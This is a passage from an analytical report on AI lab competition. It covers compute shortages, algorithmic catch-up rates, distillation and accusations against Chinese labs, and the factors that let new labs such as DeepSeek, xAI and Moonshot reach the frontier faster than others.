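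Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. With all the chips it had at the end of 2025, Anthropic could have done 10^26 operations in about four days, while the 10,500 chips Reflection used for Beam would need about six months. Reflection could do one such run, but Anthropic can test many ideas at a large scale before it decides what to train.

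## How far copying and distillation shorten the path

A lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can skip some of the work the leaders did. Because it trains later, it can use better methods and data to get the same result with less compute. It can also copy ideas that other labs have shown to work, and train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Some US officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese labs have come so close to American ones. Epoch AI doubts that all these advantages together make up for having a tenth of the compute.

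### Savings from training later

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a leader used F operations to train a model, a follower L years later needs only

F × 6^(−L)

After six months that is about 41% of the original compute, and after a year about 17%. The delay that makes up for a tenfold shortage is the one for which 6^L equals 10:

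L = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

A lab therefore needs at least about 42% of the leaders' training compute to stay within six months of them.

The sixfold figure comes from a simple model of capability:

C = k ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe, so the differences within a generation came mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six a year.

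The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, measures catching up more directly. It tracks the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of close to 60-fold, but the results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that wasteful models such as Grok-3 had inflated the numbers. Excluding Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

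| Estimate | Gain per year | Delay that offsets a tenfold shortage | Shortage that a six-month delay offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 15 months | 2.4 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 12 months | 3.2 times |
| Forum post, median | 16 times | 10 months | 4 times |
| Forum post, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 7.7 times |

The last two rows already include distillation, so adding a separate saving for it would count it twice. The sixfold estimate leaves out distilled models.

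All these calculations assume that the follower's methods and data are as good as anyone's when it trains. A lab that hasn't learned the new methods doesn't get the sixfold gain. Because that gain partly depends on copying, the benefit of copying can't simply be multiplied by it. Data may matter more than algorithms. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for most of the measured progress, and a new lab may have to buy or generate that data itself.

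The sixfold figure is also based on the assumption that small and large training runs gain proportionally the same amount. Some inventions help large runs more. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If newer inventions also help large runs more, a lab with little compute gets a smaller gain than average.

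Individual labs can be far from the average. Grok-3 and R1 came out within weeks of each other with similar scores, but their training compute differed roughly a hundredfold, which is equivalent to more than two and a half years of progress at sixfold a year. The formula can help estimate how large a compute shortage can be offset by time alone, but it can't predict when a particular lab will catch up.

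### Copying reasoning models

OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all produced their own reasoning models within nine months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, the others put serious effort into it. Epoch also heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method in about two weeks. If it is true, an experienced lab could work out the idea quickly, and most of the delay came from building the training system and finishing a model.

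DeepSeek copied less than it seems to have, since it had published its GRPO training method before o1 appeared. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put rivals further behind in development than the release dates suggest.

A similar case in biology is easier to measure. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using public information that gave the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the details. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute.

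Epoch gives several reasons to doubt that copying can offset a tenfold shortage. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. The leaders can copy too, especially from labs that publish their designs and weights. Zhipu and MiniMax also still use far more compute for experiments than for final runs, so they evidently still have to work out what to train, even with public information.

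xAI and Mistral could read the same papers and use the same rival products, but Mistral released its first reasoning model four months after xAI did. Public information gave both companies a starting point, and what they did with it depended on their staff, chips and priorities.

### Do open models catch up faster each time?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Their analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, concluded that this time had halved with every era.

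| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

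For the early era, the SemiAnalysis team chose four benchmarks that test school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. For the agentic era, it chose multi-step tests of programming, research and customer service. It scaled the scores so that the best result in each era was 100 and gave every test equal weight. It ran most of the tests itself, which is a strength, but it picked them by "personal taste and popularity", and the pattern of halving is sensitive to such choices.

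The apparent halving depends mostly on the 17-month figure for the first era. Mistral's Mixtral had equalled GPT-3.5 on MMLU and in Arena votes by December 2023, nine months after March. If Mixtral counts as the first match, the three eras took about 9, 8.5 and 5 to 6 months. In the same SemiAnalysis data, DeepSeek's V3 was level with GPT-4o, at 94.1 points to 95.5, seven months after GPT-4o's release. That was in the first era, yet it was quicker than the second era's 8.5 months. Open models do seem to have caught up faster in the agentic era, but the evidence for a regular halving is weak.

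Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, up from every 213 days in the first era, so a 4.8-month delay now spans about three releases. This helps explain why SemiAnalysis found that the time to catch up was shrinking while Chinese models' lag on the ECI stayed roughly constant.

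Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train for public benchmarks. They still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own combined measure.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to copy all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to the next token. The student tries to minimise

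loss = −Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers every possible token. If the teacher gives "large" a 60% chance and "big" 30%, the student learns that both would do. The customers of a closed model usually see only the text it writes, so they have to use

loss = −ln p_S(y)

where y is the token the teacher actually chose. People now call this distillation too. Each token carries less information, but it is still an efficient way to teach reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries has to generate about a hundred long attempts to get one worth reinforcing. A stronger teacher can often provide a good solution at the first try.

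DeepSeek tested this with R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as the students. Epoch AI compares the scores:

| Model | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (science) | Estimated compute relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 86% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 38% |
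| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 19% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 4% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes Alibaba pretrained every student on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Cloutier and colleagues give for the 72-billion-parameter version. It leaves out the compute used for the teacher.

The distillation itself took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch estimates at 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of R1's total. But Alibaba had already used almost as much compute to pretrain that student as DeepSeek used for all of R1. A company that downloads a base model can skip pretraining, but a new lab that builds its own saves mainly on post-training.

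How much distillation saves depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student used about a fifth of R1's compute and kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70% of its scores on AIME and GPQA. MATH results alone would therefore overstate how well distillation can replace a large model.

Evidence on broader ability is patchy. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements also contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are worse at recalling facts. From examples like these, Epoch guesses that distillation can bring severalfold savings overall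 and far larger ones on narrow skills.

Distillation also requires access to a teacher model, and the leading labs can keep their strongest models private, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos. To work reliably on long tasks, a model must learn from its own mistakes as well as from copied reasoning, so a lab that copies still needs its own practice tasks and large-scale reinforcement learning.

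### The accusations against Chinese labs

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. The dispute is about training on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting Claude's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax mostly sought answers about programming and tool use, and Moonshot also sought data analysis and computer vision. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected reasoning and had Claude grade answers; such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it identified all three labs with high confidence, but outsiders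 can't inspect its records. According to testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies the same month, in a memo to a House committee.

If an exchange contains 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses for MiniMax, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens from Claude, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot would have had many times the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used in the Qwen experiment, enough to improve post-training a great deal. But Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the tokens it collected from Claude would equal only about 0.2% of that.

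MiniMax had the most exchanges with Claude but hasn't clearly reached near-frontier status, while DeepSeek, with about 1% as many, was the first of the three labs to reach it. This suggests that access to Claude's answers isn't the main thing a follower needs, though three labs are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models.

US agencies made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and had significantly shortened their timelines. They also accused DeepSeek of using distillation to train V3 and R1, which would mean the fastest startup in the sample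 had help from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

DeepSeek had already said in the September 2025 version of its R1 paper that it hadn't deliberately put other models' answers into V3's pretraining data, but that the web pages it collected contained some. Moonshot and MiniMax don't seem to have answered Anthropic in any detail. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

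Officials from the two countries also discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers describing the practice openly. In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

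A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the evidence better. DeepSeek published several of its own inventions that saved a lot of compute, and distilling a few billion tokens of Claude's text can't explain those. The Chinese labs' lag on the ECI also hadn't shrunk much by April 2026, so distillation may have done more to stop the gap from widening than to close it.

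### Can a lab keep up with a tenth of the compute?

Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up for the shortage, though Epoch doesn't rule it out. Three models allow a rough test. The expected lag for each comes from applying the sixfold rule to its compute shortage.

| Model | Compute shortage | Expected lag | Lag behind the ECI trend |
|---|---|---|---|
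| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 10 times, compared with o1 | 15 months | 2 months |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1, April 2026 | more than 10 times, compared with Anthropic's total spending | over 15 months | 7 months |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling, July 2026 | up to 9 times, compared with most of the year's Claude models | up to 15 months | 12 months |

All three shortages are uncertain. The figure for o1 is speculative, and Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving far more customers than Zhipu has. Inkling's shortage depends on Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which the strongest Claude models may have exceeded.

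Inkling did about as well as the sixfold rule implies, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did much better. Seven months of general progress offsets about a threefold shortage, so Zhipu must have made up at least another threefold some other way. Epoch thinks distillation can save about that much, and the US agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling. But unusually good engineering or training for the benchmarks could also explain the extra threefold, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

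R1 is the strongest evidence against Epoch's conclusion. It nearly matched o1 within four months of o1's announcement, though o1 may have used ten times as much compute. But reasoning training was new then, and a small amount of it brought large gains. By April 2026, after the leaders had spent more than a year putting compute into the same method, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about nine months behind the trend.

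Epoch is probably right about labs that want to catch up with the leaders and keep up. The near-frontier test is easier because it allows a lag of six months. General progress over that time offsets a 2.4-fold shortage of training compute, so to make up for a tenfold shortage, distillation would have to cut the compute needed by a further factor of about four. Epoch considers a fourfold saving plausible, so a lab with a tenth of the training compute might just meet the test if everything went well. It would still have far less compute for experiments, and it could not use the sixfold rule or a stronger model's answers to find out which of its own ideas will work at a large scale.

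## What separated fast entrants from slow ones

DeepSeek got near the frontier six months sooner than xAI with far less compute, so compute can't be the whole explanation. Other possible explanations are experienced staff, a rich parent company, an early start, concentration on one line of models, and openness. The fairest test is to compare labs that started at about the same time, since they faced the same rivals and could learn from the same published work.

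### Seven labs that started in 2023

xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI all started between March and July 2023. Two more Chinese startups, Baichuan and StepFun, date from April of that year. Wang Xiaochuan, who had run the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan, which built general-purpose open-weight models before it specialised in medicine, according to LabIndex's *Baichuan*. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, had been chief scientist at Microsoft's research institute in Asia, the South China Morning Post reports.

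The figures for chips and money below cover roughly the first 18 months. The last column uses ECI scores up to September 2026, except for Baichuan and StepFun, which have no known near-frontier model.

| Lab | Chips | Outside money | What the founders brought | Change of direction | Months to near-frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10,000 A100s from the start, later at least 2,048 H800s | none | a parent's cluster, cash and engineers | none | 17 |
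| xAI | about 15,000 H100s, then 100,000 in month 18 | at least $6 billion | staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google; chips from Tesla | none | 23 |
| Moonshot | undisclosed | over $1 billion | research on language models | stopped buying users in early 2025 | 40 |
| Mistral | about 500 for its first model, then undisclosed | about €1.1 billion | work on Chinchilla and LLaMA | towards cheap models that customers run themselves | none |
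| StepFun | undisclosed | undisclosed | experience with search, large clusters and image recognition | towards phones and cars | none |
| Baichuan | undisclosed | at least $690 million | experience of running a search company | to medicine | none |
| 01.AI | rented, number undisclosed | at least $250 million | staff from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Baidu | gave up the largest models in mid-2024 | none confirmed |

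Some of these entries are uncertain. NetEase reports that Baichuan raised $690 million in July 2024, and LabIndex lists $300 million in October 2023. Both call their figure the Series A, so the larger sum may include the smaller. TMTPost (2024) dates 01.AI's founding to 16 May 2023, two months later than the usual date.

The amount of money a lab raised is a poor guide to its speed. DeepSeek raised nothing, and Baichuan raised hundreds of millions of dollars without getting close. The effect of chips is harder to judge, because four of the seven labs have said little or nothing about how many they had. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Mistral Large 2 allows a rough guess at Mistral's total, but Epoch based it partly on benchmark scores, so using it to explain those scores would be circular. At 25% utilisation, the model would have needed about 24 million H100-hours, or roughly 11,000 H100s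 for three months. That would put Mistral not far behind xAI's 15,000 in mid-2024, when the two labs' models were about equally good.

Early arrival is also a weak guide to a lab's later position. StepFun's newest model, Step 5, scores 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to TMTPost's *实测阶跃STEP-5*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late October, so Step 5 is probably some way behind the frontier. Yet Step 5 is eight points above V4.1-Flash, a smaller, cheaper model that was DeepSeek's latest release as of mid-November.

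### From a working cluster to a finished model

xAI finished pretraining Grok-3 in early January 2025, about four months after Colossus came online at the start of September 2024, according to *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the launch. xAI launched the model six weeks later. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk as saying that pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok-2.

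Reflection's chips at Colossus 2 came online in June 2026, according to FutureSearch, about four months before the company released Beam's weights. DeepSeek and Meta had large clusters from the start.

| Lab and model | Start to large cluster | Cluster to model | Main training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, Beam | 27 months | 4 months | under 4 weeks of pretraining, 4 weeks of reinforcement learning |
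| xAI, Grok-3 | 18 months | 5.5 months | about 4 months of pretraining |
| Meta, Muse Spark (restart) | 0 | just over 9 months | undisclosed |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 0 | 17 months | under 2 months of pretraining |

The final training run took up only a small part of each lab's total time. Even if it had taken no time, xAI would still have needed about 19 months, DeepSeek 15 and Reflection 29. A bigger cluster can therefore save only a few months by finishing that run sooner. It helps more by making a larger run possible, or by letting the lab do more experiments first.

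Four to six months seems to be enough only for a lab that has prepared while waiting for its chips. Before Colossus, xAI had already trained Grok-2 on about 15,000 H100s. Reflection grew from about 60 people in autumn 2025 to about 230 the following summer. Marshall reports that Reflection's work on Beam involved 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated computing environments where a model practises tasks) and as many as 883,006 virtual processors rented from Google and Amazon. Reflection could hardly have designed the tasks and the software to run them in the four months after its chips arrived.

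Preparation can take many months even when a lab already has chips. DeepSeek spent much of its 17 months inventing and testing new designs, and Meta took about nine months to hire new researchers and rebuild its training system. StepFun had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Cheng reports in *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* that the company trained its first 100-billion-parameter model in two months, on the first attempt, after a long effort to assemble computing power, data and people.

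The wait for chips varies a great deal too. xAI had Colossus running about four months after its $6 billion funding round, while Reflection waited eight months after raising $2 billion in October 2025. Radical Ventures argues that guaranteed access to compute over several years has replaced capital as the real constraint on new labs. Reflection's wait fits that view, though the company may not have been ready to use a large cluster any sooner. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) values Reflection's lease at $6.3 billion through 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so the company's access is still not guaranteed.

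### Compute

Compute helped separate fast entrants from slow ones, most clearly in the gap that opened between xAI and Mistral after Colossus came online. But chips alone weren't enough, and Meta is the best example. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI used 200,000 H100s for Grok-3, double the number Meta used to train Llama 4. Meta therefore used about 100,000, as many as Colossus had when it opened. Llama 4 Maverick came out seven weeks after Grok-3 and scored six ECI points lower.

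This comparison is weaker evidence against the compute explanation than it seems, because Maverick may have had only a small share of Meta's compute. Epoch AI notes that Meta was also using its chips to train a much larger model, Behemoth, which it reportedly discussed abandoning. Meta's failure shows that a company can waste a huge cluster, but a larger training run might still have helped.

Epoch AI argues that compute is the biggest factor in which labs can compete at the frontier. Part of its evidence is that the most important inventions, including modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. This evidence is more relevant to which labs lead than to which newcomers catch up first, because a new lab can use those inventions without having made them.

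### Experienced staff

Meta also provides the best evidence that experienced staff matter. It had plenty of chips before and after June 2025, but it returned to the leading group only after hiring researchers from its rivals. Meta made other changes too, adopting reasoning training and a new architecture, but the new researchers may have known how to make those changes.

Mistral doesn't fit this explanation well. Its founders had worked on Chinchilla and LLaMA, and were as well prepared as anyone in the group, but Mistral still has no near-frontier model on the main ECI test. Their experience seems to have helped with Mistral 7B, which took only five months. However, building a small language model was no longer a very demanding test by mid-2023. Baichuan, whose founder came from web search, released its own 7-billion-parameter model that June, two months after the company was founded.

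Founders' experience also can't explain much of the difference in speed among the newer American startups, because almost all of them have experienced founders. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new labs who came from DeepMind alone. Experience may still be necessary to compete, or at least to raise a billion dollars.

### A rich parent

High-Flyer gave DeepSeek chips, money and time, while 01.AI had to rent its chips and satisfy investors. As a result, 01.AI dropped its planned Yi-X-Large model in May or June 2024, according to Kai-Fu Lee in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). This was only 14 or 15 months after the company's founding, and before it had released its strongest model.

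Kai-Fu Lee estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 chips cost $200 million to $300 million a year. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was just over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. Such a cluster would have cost roughly 14 to 21 times that revenue. Lee said a startup that burned $500 million a year would face hard questions immediately, even if it had raised more than $1 billion.

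Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said that a deal with Alibaba's cloud division involved about 60 pretraining staff. Lee denied that he was selling the team, but most of its members moved to Alibaba. By contrast, DeepSeek's backer, High-Flyer, could keep paying for research with no prospect of a quick return.

A lab can manage without a parent company. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in early 2024 in a round led by Alibaba, and kept finding investors even after a year of expensive marketing. Having a rich parent isn't enough to make a lab fast. Microsoft's AI division had almost unlimited money but little reason to hurry while it could use OpenAI's models. A parent probably helps most when it wants a frontier model and is willing to wait for one.

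### Start dates and focus

All seven labs started within about four months of one another, so their start dates can't explain why one built a near-frontier model in 17 months and others never did. Starting a few months later seems to have made fundraising harder, but not to have been a serious handicap. Cheng reports that Light Year, a startup led by a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, absorbed much of the available money before StepFun began fundraising. StepFun had to rely on investors its founders knew, but it still reached a valuation of $1 billion in its first round.

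Starting a year or two later may matter more. None of the American startups from 2024 and 2025 has a near-frontier model yet, and the frontier now moves much faster. Meta restarted in mid-2025 and was quick, but it didn't have to build a company from nothing.

Moonshot is the best evidence that concentrating on models helps a lab move faster. It released K2 within about six months of deciding to cut its heavy advertising spending, and K2 Thinking four months later. But Moonshot could also copy much of DeepSeek's V3 when it built these models, so its new focus doesn't fully explain its speed.

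StepFun never bought users on that scale. Its managers reasoned that more users would mean bigger losses, and that consumer data was of little use for training. But it still divided its research between text, images, speech and video, and later put its models into phones and cars. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) counts 42 million devices that run them. In August 2026 StepFun reportedly separated its model work from its device business, according to TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026). Step 5 followed within four months and scored 11 points more than its preview version, though the company may have been training it well before the reorganisation.

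Falling behind can also cause a lab to change direction. Baichuan announced in April 2025 that it would refocus on medicine, and Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes this as a way to survive after DeepSeek transformed the market. If slow labs are more likely to change their plans, labs with steady plans will look faster even if steadiness doesn't speed up development.

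### Openness

Publishing weights doesn't seem to make a lab faster. DeepSeek published its weights from the beginning, and Moonshot got near the frontier after it started publishing its own. But xAI kept Grok-3's weights private and was quicker than Moonshot, while Mistral, Baichuan and 01.AI all released open models early and fell behind.

An open model release probably affects other labs, and it can speed up one rival's model while leading another to stop building its own. DeepSeek's V3 gave Moonshot a tested design for K2. It also gave 01.AI a free alternative to training its own models, and The Decoder reports that the company came to rely entirely on DeepSeek's.

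DeepSeek's open releases may have contributed to 01.AI's retreat, but the dates don't quite support The Next Web's stronger claim that they caused it. Lee told KrASIA that the restructuring began in mid-December 2024, before DeepSeek released V3, and the company had given up on Yi-X-Large six months earlier. DeepSeek's V2, however, had started a price war in May 2024, the month 01.AI began to reconsider.

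### What founders and investors say

Founders tend to credit whatever their own company had. Liang credits creative young researchers, and Musk credits speed. Hetzner reports that Musk told an interviewer any process can go faster than people expect. Jiang told reporters that StepFun appeared late because it chose to prepare first. Zhu Yibo, who runs StepFun's computing systems, named computing power, systems, data and algorithms as the core of scaling, a list that covers nearly everything involved.

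Such statements are weak evidence even when people are honest. A founder knows what the company did, but not how long it would have taken with half the chips or a different team. Founders also need to recruit staff and please investors, and Radical Ventures has a similar conflict of interest because it invests in startups that need compute. Journalists interview successful founders more often, so we hear less about failed labs with the same habits.

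Predictions are more useful because we can check them. In March 2024 Lee told Fortune (2024) that too many labs were run by researchers who cared only about making a great model, and that the "science fair phase" had to end. DeepSeek, the lab in the group that best fits that description, released R1 ten months later. In March 2025 he expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive the shakeout in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025), but Moonshot, which was not on that list, came within three points of first place in the world sixteen months later.

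Reflection's co-founder, Antonoglou, told Heath (2026) in January 2026 that he hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model that year, but Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models. Lee and Antonoglou both know a great deal about AI, so their misses suggest that even insiders can't reliably predict which labs will succeed.

### Research on latecomers

Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries that industrialised late could grow quickly by borrowing technology that others had developed. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) adds that a company needs its own research experience to recognise and use other people's discoveries.

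Differences in labs' ability to absorb ideas explain the DeepSeek and Moonshot cases well. DeepSeek had already published GRPO when OpenAI announced o1, and Moonshot ran its own experiments to improve on DeepSeek-V3's design. These differences also explain why companies with access to the same papers got such different results. But a lab's ability to absorb ideas is hard to measure separately from its success, and it would be circular to call DeepSeek good at absorbing ideas because it caught up.

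Perez and Soete argued in a 1988 paper on catching up in technology that latecomers have their best chance when a new technology is just beginning, because the leaders' experience counts for less then. Reasoning models gave newer labs such a chance. DeepSeek used it within months while Mistral took much longer, so the theory is better at explaining when newcomers can catch up than which of them will.

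Older studies of imitation are less helpful because a company that copies a drug or a machine has a fixed target. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), examined 48 products and found that imitating one took about 70% as long as developing the original. By the time a lab matched GPT-4 at that pace, GPT-4 would no longer be near the frontier. Epoch AI says economists consider the spread of ideas between companies very important, but doubts they would expect it to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

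### How much so few cases can prove

Three of the seven labs got near the frontier. An irrelevant trait that applied to exactly three labs would match those three by luck one time in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three labs from seven. With six such traits, independent of each other, the chance that at least one would match is about 16%. People also tend to look for explanations after they know who succeeded, and can adjust what counts as "experienced" or "focused" until it fits.

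Even with the restarts and later startups included, there are too few labs to tell the six explanations apart. If each explanation is either true or false of a lab, there are 64 possible combinations and only 16 labs. The advantages also tend to come together. xAI had money, chips and experienced staff at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from its success which mattered most.

The results also depend on what counts as reaching the near-frontier. On the first-match measure of lag, Mistral got there in 15 months, the fastest of the seven entrants. It would then be the best evidence that experienced founders help entrants move faster, instead of the main evidence against that idea.

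A few cases can still show that a factor wasn't essential. DeepSeek got near the frontier without outside investors or 100,000 chips, xAI without publishing Grok-3's weights, and Moonshot without a parent company. These counterexamples may not all apply to a lab that starts today, however. DeepSeek and xAI first got near the frontier between December 2024 and February 2025. Moonshot is the only one of the seven to have done so since, and its K3 model passed by a single point.
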